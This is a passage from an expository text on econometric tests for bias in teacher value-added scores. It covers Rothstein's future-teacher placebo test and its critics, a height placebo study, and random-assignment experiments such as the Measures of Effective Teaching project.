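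However, much of the gap between 0.010 and 0.056 comes from how the two figures are calculated. Each is the covariance between a teacher's score and prior scores, divided by the variance of prior scores. All students in a class have the same teacher, so the covariance is the same whether one uses individual scores or class averages. The variance is much smaller for class averages, and a one-point difference between two classes is very large. Deeb's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between a teacher's value-added and her class's average prior score. Sorting does occur, mostly matching better classes with better teachers, but it is weaker than 0.056 suggests.

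Even modest sorting of this kind can also produce cancellation through the statistical model rather than through the principal. This can happen when the model includes a constant for each school but, unlike Chetty and colleagues' model, none for each teacher. As they point out, such a model attributes every difference between schools to the schools themselves and treats the average teacher as equally good everywhere. A teacher's score is then her true effect minus the average teacher effect at her school. The error in the score is that average with its sign reversed. The error's covariance with true quality is exactly minus the error's variance, so forecast bias is zero by construction.

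This is no coincidence, and the errors need not be small. If 15% of the variance in true effects lies between schools, as Chetty and colleagues' estimate implies, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, then the errors have a standard deviation of 0.058 and a correlation with quality of −0.39. This is close to the canceling case above. An average teacher at a school with an excellent staff would get a negative score, and an experiment that measured only forecast bias would not detect the problem.

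Chetty and colleagues' teacher constants guard against this. Deeb compared scores with and without teacher constants in a model that controls for class and school averages. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.965, but some teachers had positive scores with the constants and negative scores without them.

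## A test on teachers the students have not yet had

An economist cannot directly check whether a principal sorted students on something missing from the records. Rothstein (2010) used a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what her students learned in fourth grade, before she taught them. If a value-added model still shows her having an "effect" on their fourth-grade gains, she probably received students who had unusually good or bad fourth-grade years. If the school had assigned classes by lottery, such effects would appear only by chance.

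### When sorting harms the score

The future-teacher test detects sorting, but sorting biases a teacher's score only if students are sorted on a trait that also predicts their gains in her class. Suppose ten children miss a month of fourth grade and gain 6 points that year instead of the usual 10. In fifth grade they gain the usual 10. If the principal puts all ten in one fifth-grade class, their new teacher appears to have lowered their fourth-grade gains by 4 points, but her score for their fifth-grade gains is unbiased.

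Now suppose the ten children attended all year and had colds on the day of the fourth-grade test, which lowered each child's score by 4 points. They again gain 6 points in fourth grade, but in fifth grade they gain 14. The future-teacher test gives the same result as before, but this time the teacher gets 4 points of credit that she did not earn.

The two cases differ in how fourth-grade gains relate to fifth-grade gains. If $g_c$ is the amount by which the students in fifth-grade class $c$ beat the average gain in fourth grade, then roughly

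$$\text{unearned credit of class } c = k \times g_c$$

where $k$ is the extra gain in fifth grade that goes with each extra point of gain in fourth. In the first case $k$ is 0, and in the second it is −1. The future-teacher test shows whether $g_c$ differs between classes. To conclude that a score is biased, one also needs to know that $k$ is not zero.

In North Carolina, students' gains in consecutive years had a correlation of about −0.38 after Rothstein removed classroom differences, mostly because of mean reversion. His 2009 companion article reports that, within schools, the fourth-grade reading gain explains 18% of the variation in fifth-grade gains but only 0.2% of the variation in fifth-grade scores. If a principal sorts students by last year's gains, this matters for a model based on gains, because those gains help predict the students' next measured gains even though they are almost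 useless for predicting their scores.

### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

The main sample in the 2010 article has 60,740 students in 3,040 fifth-grade classrooms at 868 schools, or about 20 students per classroom and three or four classrooms per school. Students took reading and math tests at the end of each grade and also at the start of third grade. The state's records did not name their teachers, so Rothstein used the person who gave the test, who was usually the regular teacher in these grades, and checked the names against personnel files.

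To test the gain model, he ran the same regression twice and changed only the outcome:

$$Y_{i5} - Y_{i4} = s + \theta_c + \text{error}$$

$$Y_{i4} - Y_{i3} = s + \pi_c + \text{error}$$

In both lines, $c$ is the student's *fifth*-grade classroom and $s$ is a constant for the school, so the estimates compare each teacher only with colleagues at the same school. The first line gives the usual estimate of a teacher's effect. In the second, $\pi_c$ is her apparent effect on her students in the year before she taught them, which should be zero for every teacher if classes are balanced.

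The fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on fourth-grade gains had a standard deviation of about 0.08, not zero, even after a correction for chance. These impossible effects were more than half as large as the teachers' estimated effects on fifth-grade gains, which had a standard deviation of 0.15 in math and 0.11 in reading. The fifth-grade figures are typical for the field. A table in Hanushek and Rivkin (2010) lists estimates from several states and cities that range from 0.11 to 0.26 in math and from 0.08 to 0.18 in reading.

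The correction for chance is important here, because small classes differ even when nobody sorts them. The companion article, which uses a slightly different sample and only reading scores, gives the figures before and after:

| Outcome | Spread of fifth-grade teachers' "effects" | After removing chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-grade gain | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| Fourth-grade gain | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| Third-grade gain | 0.170 | 0.097 |

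With about 18 students per teacher, chance accounted for about two thirds of the variance in fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects on fourth-grade gains. The remaining third was too large to be chance. The same teachers also appeared to affect third-grade gains, two years before they met the students.

Fifth-grade teachers could also appear to affect fourth-grade gains for a less troubling reason. If an excellent fourth-grade teacher's whole class moves on together to one fifth-grade teacher, the second teacher will appear to have raised gains that the first teacher caused. Rothstein therefore added controls for the fourth-grade teacher, but they made almost no difference to the results.

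The companion article also shows the false effects leaking into the real scores. Across fifth-grade teachers, the apparent effect on fourth-grade gains and the estimated effect on fifth-grade gains had a correlation of −0.35 after the correction for chance. In other words, the teachers whom the gain model rated highly tended to be those whose students had just had a poor year. Mean reversion alone would produce a correlation of about −0.30, if a teacher's true quality had nothing to do with her students' earlier gains:

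$$\frac{-0.4 \times 0.080}{0.107} \approx -0.30$$

The 0.08 is the size of the differences in last year's gains, not the size of the bias. At a rebound of 0.4 per point, those differences produce errors of only about 0.03 in this year's effects. The full error in the gain model is larger, because classes also differ in other things that predict gains, such as the level of last year's score.

### The two models with more controls

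A fifth-grade teacher can have an "effect" on fourth-grade gains even if the prior-score model is correct. The model is consistent with principals sorting students on fourth-grade scores, and students with high fourth-grade scores have often made large gains that year. Later critics of the test focused on this point, because a crude version of the test can reject a model that gives unbiased scores. The model does assume that principals don't sort further among students with the same fourth-grade scores. If two classes match on fourth-grade scores but one did better in third grade, the principal used information other than fourth-grade scores.

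In the companion article, adding third-grade scores to the model changed teachers' estimated effects. If classes had been balanced on those scores, the estimates would have stayed the same, apart from chance. The 2010 article also rejects this model.

Rothstein used a different prediction to test the student-constant model, which allows sorting on lasting traits. A naturally fast learner presumably learned fast in both third and fourth grade. A fifth-grade teacher who regularly receives such students should therefore have equally large apparent effects on third-grade and fourth-grade gains. Across all teachers, the two sets of false effects should have a correlation of 1 once chance is removed. If the trait can help in one grade and hurt in the other, the correlation could instead be −1, but no value in between is consistent with the model.

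The correlation was about zero in the 2010 article and −0.36 in the companion article's sample, both far from either permitted value. It can be negative because the test at the end of third grade enters both gains, positively in the third-grade gain and negatively in the fourth-grade gain. A class full of students who did unexpectedly well on that test will show a large third-grade gain followed by a small fourth-grade gain. These principals were responding to how particular years had gone, or to something correlated with it, and not only to students' permanent traits. A constant for each student cannot account for that.

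This result was a problem for researchers who had relied on student constants to correct for sorting. Rothstein concludes that a model can account for this sorting only if it includes measures of whatever the principal bases her decisions on.

### How many teachers would be misjudged

With 60,000 students, a test can reject a model because of an imbalance too small to matter, so rejection does not show that the model's scores are useless. Rothstein therefore went on to estimate how much the imbalance biased the scores.

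His first estimate comes from a comparison with his fullest model, which gives the right answer if principals sort students only on recorded traits. The last column below uses the errors from that comparison to calculate the share of teachers in a model's top fifth who truly belong there. The calculation assumes that teacher effects and errors follow bell curves and that there are enough students for chance to average out. A random ranking would get 20% right.

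| What the model uses | Standard deviation of errors | Top-fifth teachers correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Class average score, no controls | 0.171 | 48% |
| Gains | 0.070 | 64% |
| Score, controlling for last year's reading score | 0.035 | 81% |
| Score, controlling for three earlier reading scores | 0.018 | 90% |

By this measure the prior-score model does reasonably well. In any single year, chance is a bigger problem than sorting. With one class per teacher, even the fullest model would correctly identify only about 62% of the top fifth of teachers, and the prior-score model about 59%. Chance errors shrink as a teacher teaches more classes, but Rothstein writes that sorting errors can't be expected to do the same in North Carolina, where teachers' assignments are related from year to year.

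Adding more earlier scores is often an easy improvement for research, but it is less useful to a district. Students who moved into the state or missed a test drop out of the calculation, and third-grade teachers' students have no three-year history to control for because they are taking the state tests for the first time.

Rothstein's second estimate comes from his scenarios in which the principal knows more than the records show. In each of them, she places students according to

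$$\lambda_i = I_i + \eta_i$$

where $I_i$ is her prediction of how much the student will achieve or gain, and $\eta_i$ is everything else she cares about, such as keeping friends together. All students in a class have the same $\lambda$. The share of the variation in her predictions that lies between classes is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_\eta}$$

Rothstein inferred this share from how far classes differ in past scores, so his estimate depends on how much else the principal knows. If past scores are a small part of her prediction, even slight differences between classes in past scores imply strong sorting on the prediction as a whole. When she knows each student's true achievement history, 8% of the variation in predicted true gains lies between classes. The share rises to 17% if she has other knowledge that is equally informative, and to 25% if she can foresee growth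 perfectly.

The following shares come from four of his scenarios. The conversion is the same as before, but it also assumes that errors are unrelated to teachers' true quality.

| What the principal predicts, and from what | Correct with last year's score controlled | Correct with three earlier scores controlled |
|---|---|---|
| True growth, from true achievement history | 95% | 98% |
| True growth, from that history and equally informative other knowledge | 69% | 70% |
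| Measured gains, from test scores and one other noisy record | 77% | 89% |
| Measured gains, from true achievement history and test scores | 55% | 69% |

In the second row, the older scores are almost no help, because they reveal nothing about the child's home life or temperament.

Rothstein's figures also give a reason to doubt the scenarios about measured gains. In the last row, sorting would give the gain model errors with a standard deviation of 0.149, but the estimated effects, which include those errors, have a standard deviation of only 0.114. This is possible only if better teachers get classes with worse prospects for gains, with a correlation between the two of −0.6 or stronger. On recorded traits, the correlation in the gain model was only −0.09. The third row has a milder version of this problem. Its errors, with a standard deviation of 0.111, would leave almost no room for real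 differences between teachers unless they were also partly offset in this way.

The scenarios about true growth pass this check, so most of the disagreement is about the first two rows. They differ only in whether principals know, and use, things about a child's future progress that her past achievement does not reveal. Principals probably do know such things, because they hear about a divorce or about a child who has started to enjoy reading. It is much less clear whether they sort students on this knowledge in proportion to its predictive value, as the model assumes. A principal might put a grieving child with the kindest teacher without thinking about test scores. Rothstein measured the differences in past scores between classes, but principals' use of unrecorded knowledge is an assumption.

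On the other hand, he notes that his model understates the sorting because it assumes that classes are perfectly uniform in $\lambda$. Real classes never are, particularly in a school with only three or four classes per grade. His data also come from a period when little depended on an individual teacher's score. If scores affected pay or dismissal, he expects that teachers would lobby for students likely to post large gains, and that principals would grant the requests of teachers they favor. The bias would then be larger than any in the North Carolina records.

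### Effects that fade

Rothstein found another weakness in value-added scores, one that would remain even if schools assigned every class at random. Teachers' effects on their students' scores at the end of the year correlated only 0.33 to 0.51 with their effects on the same students' scores a year later. At those correlations, only 34% to 44% of the teachers in the top fifth on the first measure would be in the top fifth on the second. Some teachers apparently raise scores in ways that do not last, and an ordinary value-added score does not distinguish them from teachers whose effects persist.

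A later study of a large urban district, Gilraine and Pope's *Making Teaching Last* (2020), supports the same conclusion. It splits each teacher's value-added into a part that lasts into the next year and a part that does not, mainly by using next year's test score as the outcome and adding a constant for next year's teacher. The lasting part made up about 40% of the standard measure. Students whose elementary teachers had a high lasting part were more likely to graduate from high school and had better grades there, but a high short-lived part brought no such benefit. If the district dismissed the bottom 5% of its teachers, more than 70% of those dismissed under the standard measure would keep their jobs under the lasting one. These estimates require even stronger assumptions about class assignment than Rothstein's models do. For two years in a row, schools must not sort students by unrecorded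 factors that affect achievement, and they must choose each child's next teacher without regard to who taught her this year.

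## When the test fails without any bias

Rothstein regards a failed future-teacher test as a bad sign, but not as proof that a model's scores are biased. In correspondence that Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, cite from an early version of Chetty and colleagues' study, he called the test "neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be bias in a VA estimate". A failure is a bad sign because a student's results tend to be related from year to year, so a class with unusual past results will probably have unusual future results too, whoever teaches it.

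Sorting on earlier gains might still leave scores almost unchanged, for two reasons. Earlier gains may add little to the prediction of this year's results once a model controls for the prior score. Sorting may also change from year to year, so the errors tend to cancel over several classes.

Rothstein's critics go further. They argue that a model can fail the test when its scores are not biased at all.

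### Classes formed on the prior score alone

In Goldhaber and Chaplin's central case, the prior-score model is exactly right. Using only fourth-grade scores and a little randomness, a principal ranks students and divides the ranking into fifth-grade classes. Among students with the same fourth-grade score, chance alone decides who gets which teacher, so a model that controls for that score gives unbiased results.

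Rothstein's test of this model asks whether fifth-grade teachers predict third-grade scores among students with the same fourth-grade score:

$$Y_{i3} = \phi\, Y_{i4} + \pi_c + \text{error}$$

Here $c$ is the student's fifth-grade class. Even if the principal used only fourth-grade scores to assign students, $\pi_c$ differs between classes because the regression fits a straight line to a curved relationship between fourth-grade and third-grade scores.

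Differences between fourth-grade teachers cause the bend. Suppose a school has two fourth-grade teachers, and one is much better. Most students with high fourth-grade scores had the better teacher, and most students with low scores had the other one. Part of the difference between a student who scored 50 and one who scored 60 is therefore due to their teachers, not to what they knew in third grade, so third-grade scores rise more slowly with fourth-grade scores in this middle range than at either end. In the invented example below, the principal forms four classes, and the regression estimates that each additional fourth-grade point goes with 0.8 more third-grade points.

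| Fifth-grade class | Average fourth-grade score | Average third-grade score | Third-grade score minus 0.8 × fourth-grade score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 6 |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 7 |
| 3 | 60 | 53 | 5 |
| 4 | 70 | 62 | 6 |

The teacher of class 2 appears to have raised her students' third-grade scores by a point, and the teacher of class 3 appears to have lowered hers by a point, although neither had met the students yet. The bend does not distort the teachers' actual scores, because in this case fifth-grade results do follow a straight line. A student who reached 60 with a good teacher's help has the same prospects as one who reached 60 without it.

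Goldhaber and Chaplin simulated this case with 800 teachers and 16,000 students. They set each teacher's true effect themselves, so they could test for bias directly and compare the result with the future-teacher test. In the table, a test statistic above 1.10 is significant at the 5% level. The last column gives the correlation, corrected for chance, between teachers' scores and their true effects.

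| What the principal uses to form classes | Test for actual bias | Future-teacher test | Correlation with true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade score | 0.98 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Fourth-grade and third-grade scores | 0.95 | 8.34 | 0.99 |
| Fourth-grade score and fourth-grade teacher | 0.95 | 8.91 | 1.00 |
| Fourth-grade score, if good years tend to precede bad ones | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| A trait that affects fifth-grade learning but is unrelated to earlier scores | 3.34 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

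In the first three rows, the model fails the future-teacher test although its scores are unbiased. The fourth row is closest to the pattern Rothstein found in North Carolina, and its scores are slightly biased, though detecting the bias takes a larger simulation. Even when Goldhaber and Chaplin made the reversal between good and bad years much stronger, the correlation between the scores and the true effects stayed at 0.93 or above.

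The last row shows the opposite mistake. Suppose a child discovers a love of reading over the summer, and the principal hears about it before she forms the classes. That new interest affects fifth-grade learning but not earlier scores, so the model passes the test even though its scores are seriously biased.

The size of the false effects is also a poor guide to the size of the bias. In the central case, fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on third-grade scores had a standard deviation of 0.149, slightly more than that of their estimated effects on fifth-grade scores. The test statistic of 1.27 implies that about four-fifths of the variance in these third-grade "effects" is chance. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is still more than half the spread of true teacher effects in the simulation, even though the simulation has no bias.

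The simulated principal sorts students far more strictly than most real ones. The random part of her sorting has a standard deviation of only 0.2, compared with about 1 for the scores. When Goldhaber and Chaplin raised it to 1, the model passed the test with 20 students per teacher but failed with 60. Controlling for the earlier score with a curve instead of a straight line did not reliably solve the problem either. With enough data, the test can detect a curve too slight to matter in practice.

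The central case probably does not fully explain Rothstein's results. In that case, third-grade scores add no information about fifth-grade learning once the model controls for fourth-grade scores, so adding them would change teachers' estimated effects only by chance. In North Carolina, adding them did change the estimates. This also weakens the second row of the table as a defense of the model. Principals may well use third-grade scores, because many states do not release the spring results until after schools have formed their classes. But the simulation assumes that third-grade scores matter only through fourth-grade scores, and in Rothstein's data they carried extra information.

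The third row describes a school that keeps some groups of students together from one year to the next. Rothstein had largely dealt with this possibility by controlling for the fourth-grade teacher.

### Too few students per teacher

Kinsler's objection in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (2012) concerns small samples and applies mainly to the student-constant model. Rothstein tested this model only on students who had stayed at one school and had complete records, which left an average of 11 students per teacher.

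Kinsler simulated 900 fifth-grade teachers and counted how often the model failed Rothstein's test at the 5% level. In one set of simulations, principals sorted students only on lasting ability, so the model was right and should have failed 5% of the time. In the other, principals also sorted on each student's luck on last year's test, so the model was wrong and should have failed nearly every time.

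| Students per teacher | Failures when the model is right | Failures when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 49% | 47% |
| 50 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

The two columns are nearly identical, so the test result provides almost no evidence about whether the model is right. False alarms are common in small samples because the teacher estimates are very noisy and the usual formula for measuring that noise works badly with so few students.

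In large samples, the test can instead pass a model that is wrong. The test allows lasting ability to matter more in one grade than in another, by any ratio. If principals sort students on last year's luck, fifth-grade teachers have large false effects on fourth-grade gains and hardly any on third-grade gains. The model can fit both by making ability matter 25 times as much in fourth grade, and it then passes. When Kinsler fixed the ratio at 1, the wrong model failed every time. Rothstein's estimated ratios were 0.14 in math and 1.17 in reading, so false alarms were the more likely problem in his data.

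The simpler models are less vulnerable, but how much less depends on the simulation. Rothstein's simulations, with 20 students per teacher, produced false alarms 8% to 9% of the time instead of 5%. Kinsler changed the assumptions slightly and got 25% for the gain model.

Rothstein also used simulations to judge his results for the prior-score model, which gave p-values of 0.086 in math and 0.018 in reading. At the 5% level, the model therefore fails only in reading. Goldhaber and Chaplin note that his published p-values for this kind of test range from 0.001 to 0.162, depending on the version. The statistical evidence against the prior-score model is therefore fairly weak, even if a failure does mean bias.

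### A retest with the same North Carolina students

Kinsler proposed another test for sorting that a student constant cannot absorb. It fits two models of test scores, one with next year's teachers and one without, and checks whether including those teachers improves the fit by more than chance would. In his main simulations, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, even with only 10 students per teacher, and always detected sorting on last year's luck.

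The new test can still mislead if the model of learning is wrong. The student-constant model assumes that a teacher's effect on a student's score is permanent. If the effect fades, the model's errors contain the faded part of earlier teachers' effects, which can be related to the next class assignment. In Kinsler's simulations, principals sorted students only on lasting ability, but a model that assumed no fading still failed the test 11% of the time when effects faded by half each year and 28% of the time when they disappeared after a year.

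He applied the test to the cohort of North Carolina students that Rothstein had used, under three assumptions about how much of a teacher's effect persists from one year to the next.

| Share of the effect that survives each year | p-value, math | p-value, reading |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 35% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| None of it | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The middle row is the most realistic, because Rothstein and others have found that teachers' effects fade quickly. Under that assumption, the data show no sign of the sorting that Rothstein reported.

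This result depends on a second assumption, that chance errors have the same variance for all students. When Kinsler used tests that drop this assumption, they again rejected the model with no lasting effects, with p-values close to zero. He trusts these tests less because they give too many false alarms in small samples. His preference is reasonable, but the p-values from the tests he prefers are suspiciously high. A well-calibrated test should give a p-value of 0.99 or more only about once in a hundred times. Either the assumption about errors does not fit these data, or schools balance their classes more evenly than chance would.

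Kinsler's retest therefore makes Rothstein's finding less certain but doesn't overturn it. His simulations also suggest that the dispute may matter less for the scores than for the test. With 20 students per teacher, estimated and true teacher effects correlated at 0.61 when principals sorted students only on ability, and at 0.57 when they also sorted on last year's luck.

### Several years of classes

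Rothstein's main sample has only one class per teacher. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Does Student Sorting Invalidate Value-Added Models of Teacher Effectiveness*, asked whether the false effects shrink when each teacher has several classes. They used math scores from San Diego, where sorting was fairly mild. Prior scores among each teacher's students had a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 0.90 if schools had assigned students at random and 0.32 if they had sorted them perfectly by score.

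With one year of data, they got much the same result as Rothstein. Fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on fourth-grade gains had a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the fourth-grade teachers who had taught the students. They then combined several years of data, added more controls, and finally limited the sample to fifth-grade teachers who had taught in every year. The table shows the spread of the false effects, corrected for chance.

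| What the model includes | All fifth-grade teachers | Those who taught every year |
|---|---|---|
| Prior score and student traits | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus school constants and traits | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus student constants | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Only the model in the bottom right cell passed the test, with a p-value of 0.25. Koedel and Betts conclude that a detailed model with several years of data can make the sorting problem statistically insignificant, at least in San Diego. They attribute this to sorting that changes from year to year and averages out.

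Averaging is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, and some of it was probably luck. Leaving out any one of the three years returned the spread to between 0.06 and 0.09, and the model failed again. If the sorting were completely different every year, adding a third class would multiply the spread by $\sqrt{2/3}$, reducing it from about 0.07 to 0.06, not to zero.

Some of the sorting also lasted from year to year, and more years of data cannot remove the effect of that part. Koedel and Betts looked at fifth-grade teachers who taught in all three years and calculated how much each year's students had gained, on average, in fourth grade. If teachers' classes differed only by chance or by sorting that changed every year, the correlations between a teacher's averages for different years should be close to zero. They were 0.30 to 0.36, and 0.14 to 0.30 after the researchers subtracted each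 student's own average gain.

Koedel and Betts also consider whether the failures in the first two rows could arise without bias if principals sorted students only on fourth-grade scores. That explanation holds only if those scores capture everything relevant about a student's readiness for fifth grade. Koedel and Betts doubt that they do, because in San Diego, as in North Carolina, last year's teacher still helped predict this year's results after the model controlled for last year's score.

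Even if several years of data help, a school often has to judge a new teacher without them. Koedel and Betts warn against relying on value-added scores from a teacher's first year or two.

### Teachers' "effects" on height

The test can also use the current teacher instead of next year's, with an outcome that teachers can't affect. In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021) used height, which New York City schools measure every year as part of a fitness program. Their model for fourth and fifth graders controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, last year's height and the number of days between measurements, among other things.

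Fourth-grade teachers' "effects" on height had a standard deviation of 0.22, or about 0.65 inches, compared with 0.29 for math and 0.26 for English. Children in this study grew about 2.5 inches between fourth and fifth grade, so a teacher one standard deviation above average would appear to add about a quarter of a year's growth. Comparing teachers only within the same school reduced the standard deviation for height to between 0.16 and 0.17.

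Chance differences between small classes do not explain the whole result. Bitler and colleagues shuffled students among teachers 499 times and recalculated the effects each time. The real effects varied significantly more than the shuffled ones, so something must have affected whole classes at once.

Lasting sorting is unlikely to explain the apparent effects on height. More than 60% of schools appeared to sort students by earlier achievement, but there was little sign of sorting by earlier height. A teacher's apparent effect on height in one year was almost uncorrelated with her effect in another year, whereas effects on test scores persisted. The teachers who seemed to make children taller also did not tend to raise test scores. In models that separate a teacher's lasting effect from one-year differences between classes, the effect on height fell to zero.

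The cause therefore seems to be noise that a whole class shares for one year. For example, a gym teacher might measure the students in one class with their shoes on. Careless measurement can't be the only cause, though, because the pattern also appeared in a national survey in which trained staff measured younger children's height.

The height study is less informative about sorting than the San Diego results, because a principal could sort students on motivation without changing any class's average height. In San Diego, differences in students' earlier gains partly persisted from one of a teacher's classes to the next, so one-year noise cannot fully explain them.

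### How to read a pass or a failure

Before interpreting a placebo test, a researcher should simulate how often an unbiased model would fail it with the same number of students per teacher. If the real model fails by a wider margin than in the simulations, the researcher should check whether the differences between classes also predict later learning, given the model's controls.

| Result | What one may conclude | What remains possible |
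|---|---|---|
| A model fails the future-teacher test with few students per teacher | Very little, unless simulations show that false alarms are rare | The model may be sound |
| A model fails with many students per teacher | Classes differ in earlier results in a way the model does not capture | The cause may be harmless, such as a bend in the relationship between scores |
| A model fails, and the differences between classes persist and predict later learning | The scores are probably biased | The bias may be small |
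| A model passes with few students per teacher | Very little, because the test may miss sorting | The scores may be badly biased |
| A model passes with many students and several years per teacher | There is no sign of lasting sorting on anything visible in earlier scores | Principals may sort on traits that earlier scores do not reflect |
| Teachers appear to affect height in a single year | The model mistakes differences between classes for effects of teachers | Scores based on several years may be sound |
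| Teachers have no lasting effect on height | The model separates one-year noise from lasting differences | Principals may sort on traits that affect learning but not height |

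## Checking the scores by assigning classes at random

Placebo tests can show that classes differ, but not how well a teacher's score would predict her results with students she got by chance. Researchers can measure this directly by running the experiment that defines forecast bias. They compute scores from years when principals filled classes in the usual way, match teachers with classes by lottery the next year, and regress the new results on the old scores:

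$$Y_i = \lambda\,\hat{\theta}_j + s_g + \text{error}$$

Here $Y_i$ is a student's test score at the end of the lottery year, $\hat{\theta}_j$ is her teacher's score from earlier years, and $s_g$ is a constant for each group of teachers who drew classes from the same lottery. A slope $\lambda$ of 1 means no forecast bias. If the scores reflected only sorting, the slope would be 0. The researchers have to shrink the scores first, because otherwise chance errors in them would make the slope less than 1 even without bias.

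### From Los Angeles to six districts

Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published an early experiment of this kind in 2008. It covered 78 pairs of classrooms in Los Angeles. The two teachers in each pair worked at the same school, and the principal had to be willing to give either class to either teacher. Kane and Staiger concluded that value-added scores predicted the results without bias. They later ran a third experiment with Bacher-Hicks and Chin. *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (2017) combines its math results with those of the two earlier experiments. The combined figures imply that the Los Angeles slope in math was about 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.18.

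*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reports on a second, much larger experiment. It was part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded in six districts, including New York City, Dallas and Memphis. The main analysis covers 1,181 teachers of math or English in grades 4 to 8. In 2010, principals named groups of two or more teachers who would teach the same grade and subject that fall and who they thought could teach any of the group's classes. The schools drew up the class lists, and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned the lists to teachers. Principals could still decide which students to put in a class together, but no longer chose who taught each class.

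The 2009–10 scores combined value-added, student surveys and ratings of videotaped lessons. The researchers weighted each part by how well it predicted a teacher's value-added in 2008–09, and value-added got the most weight.

### When students leave their assigned class

Many students did not stay with their randomly assigned teacher. Some students changed schools or classes, some teachers changed grades, and some schools ignored the random assignments.

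| District | Students who stayed with the assigned teacher | Difference in actual teachers' scores per point of difference in assigned teachers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 66% | 0.74 |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 63% | 0.52 |
| Hillsborough County | 56% | 0.38 |
| New York City | 45% | 0.16 |
| Denver | 40% | −0.08 |
| Memphis | 27% | 0.28 |

The last column is usually lower than the share who stayed, partly because some students moved to another teacher in the same lottery. If one student stays with the better teacher and another moves from her to the worse one, the two cancel out. In Denver, some groups included both teachers certified to teach Spanish-speaking students and teachers who were not, so the schools could not follow the lottery.

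Comparing students by the teacher they actually had would bring sorting back in, since a parent who gets a child moved in September may be the kind who also helps with homework. Leaving out the students who moved would cause the same problem. Kane and colleagues instead used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the differences the lottery created:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{effect of the assigned teacher's score on test results}}{\text{effect of the assigned teacher's score on the actual teacher's score}}$$

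Across the six districts, students who drew a teacher whose score was 0.10 higher ended up with one whose score was only 0.029 higher on average. If their test results were 0.028 higher, the slope would be 0.028/0.029, or just under 1. The method assumes that the lottery affected results only through the teacher a student ended up with.

This dilution makes small chance differences matter more. Students who drew a teacher with a score 0.10 higher also had prior scores 0.02 to 0.03 higher. A fair lottery can produce a gap that size, but the difference in the teaching they received was also only about 0.03. Kane and colleagues therefore controlled for prior scores in the lottery year as well. Without these controls, their main estimate of the slope rises from 0.96 to 1.34 and its standard error doubles.

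### What the experiments found

The slope was 0.96 for math and English combined (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.20), 1.04 for math alone, and 0.70 for English alone. When Kane and colleagues used only value-added, without the videos and surveys, the combined slope was 1.15, which is also consistent with 1.

The English result depends heavily on a few teachers. One fifth-grade class went from 0.24 standard deviations above its district's average to 1.46 above in a single year, then fell to 0.48 below the next year. On a separate reading test that the researchers gave in the year of the high scores, the class was only slightly above average. Kane and colleagues suspected that the state scores were wrong, and left out teachers in the top 1% of value-added throughout. They cite an earlier study of Chicago that found signs of cheating in some of the classes with the largest gains. With every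 teacher included, the English slope is only 0.38 and could be zero, while the math slope hardly changes. Leaving out just the top 0.5% brings the English slope back to 0.68. The exclusion seems reasonable, but a district that computes scores automatically would have given that class's teacher a very high score.

In the same experiment, Kane and colleagues also rated teachers on their students' average scores, without controlling for prior scores or anything else. The slope was 0.23, so these ratings exaggerated the differences between teachers more than fourfold. Shrinkage did not prevent this, because some teachers got strong classes every year, which made their averages look reliable. With the full controls but no shrinkage, the slope was 0.43, so a teacher rated 5 points ahead of a colleague could expect to be only about 2 points ahead with new students. Many districts did not shrink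 their scores.

The third experiment, by Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, was small, but most students (71% of 1,177) stayed all year with the teacher the lottery assigned them. It involved 66 fourth- and fifth-grade math teachers in four East Coast districts, in 21 groups of two and 8 groups of three. The researchers also tested lesson ratings and student surveys, since a well-behaved class can make a teacher look good to an observer too. For each measure, they checked how well predictions from ordinary years matched the results after the lottery.

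| Measure | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| State math test | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Math test written for the study | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| Observers' ratings of math instruction | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Observers' ratings of general classroom practice | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Student survey | −0.23 | 0.78 |

The first three slopes are clearly above zero and consistent with 1. The last two are too imprecise to be useful. The survey did badly partly because the researchers did not have the same students' answers from the year before, so they could not control for them as they did for prior test scores. The teachers in the lottery also differed much less from one another on the survey than other teachers in the study did, so there was little variation to predict.

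Teachers' effects on students' attitudes and behaviors may be harder to score fairly than their effects on test results. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) found that estimates of these effects predicted students' outcomes after random assignment, but that some of the estimates had large biases. Blazar considers the estimates better suited to matching teachers with training than to making decisions about their jobs.

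### Which controls remove sorting

Kane and colleagues also used the lottery to judge each control separately. They computed every teacher's score several times, each time with fewer controls. The difference between two versions is the part of the score that the extra control removes. That part should predict students' results in the lottery year with a slope near 1 if it reflects teaching, and near 0 if it reflects only sorting.

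For students' own prior scores, the slope was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. Almost everything this control removes is therefore sorting. For students' demographic traits, the slope was −0.03, but the standard error was 0.52, so the experiment can't settle the long argument over whether to control for poverty and race.

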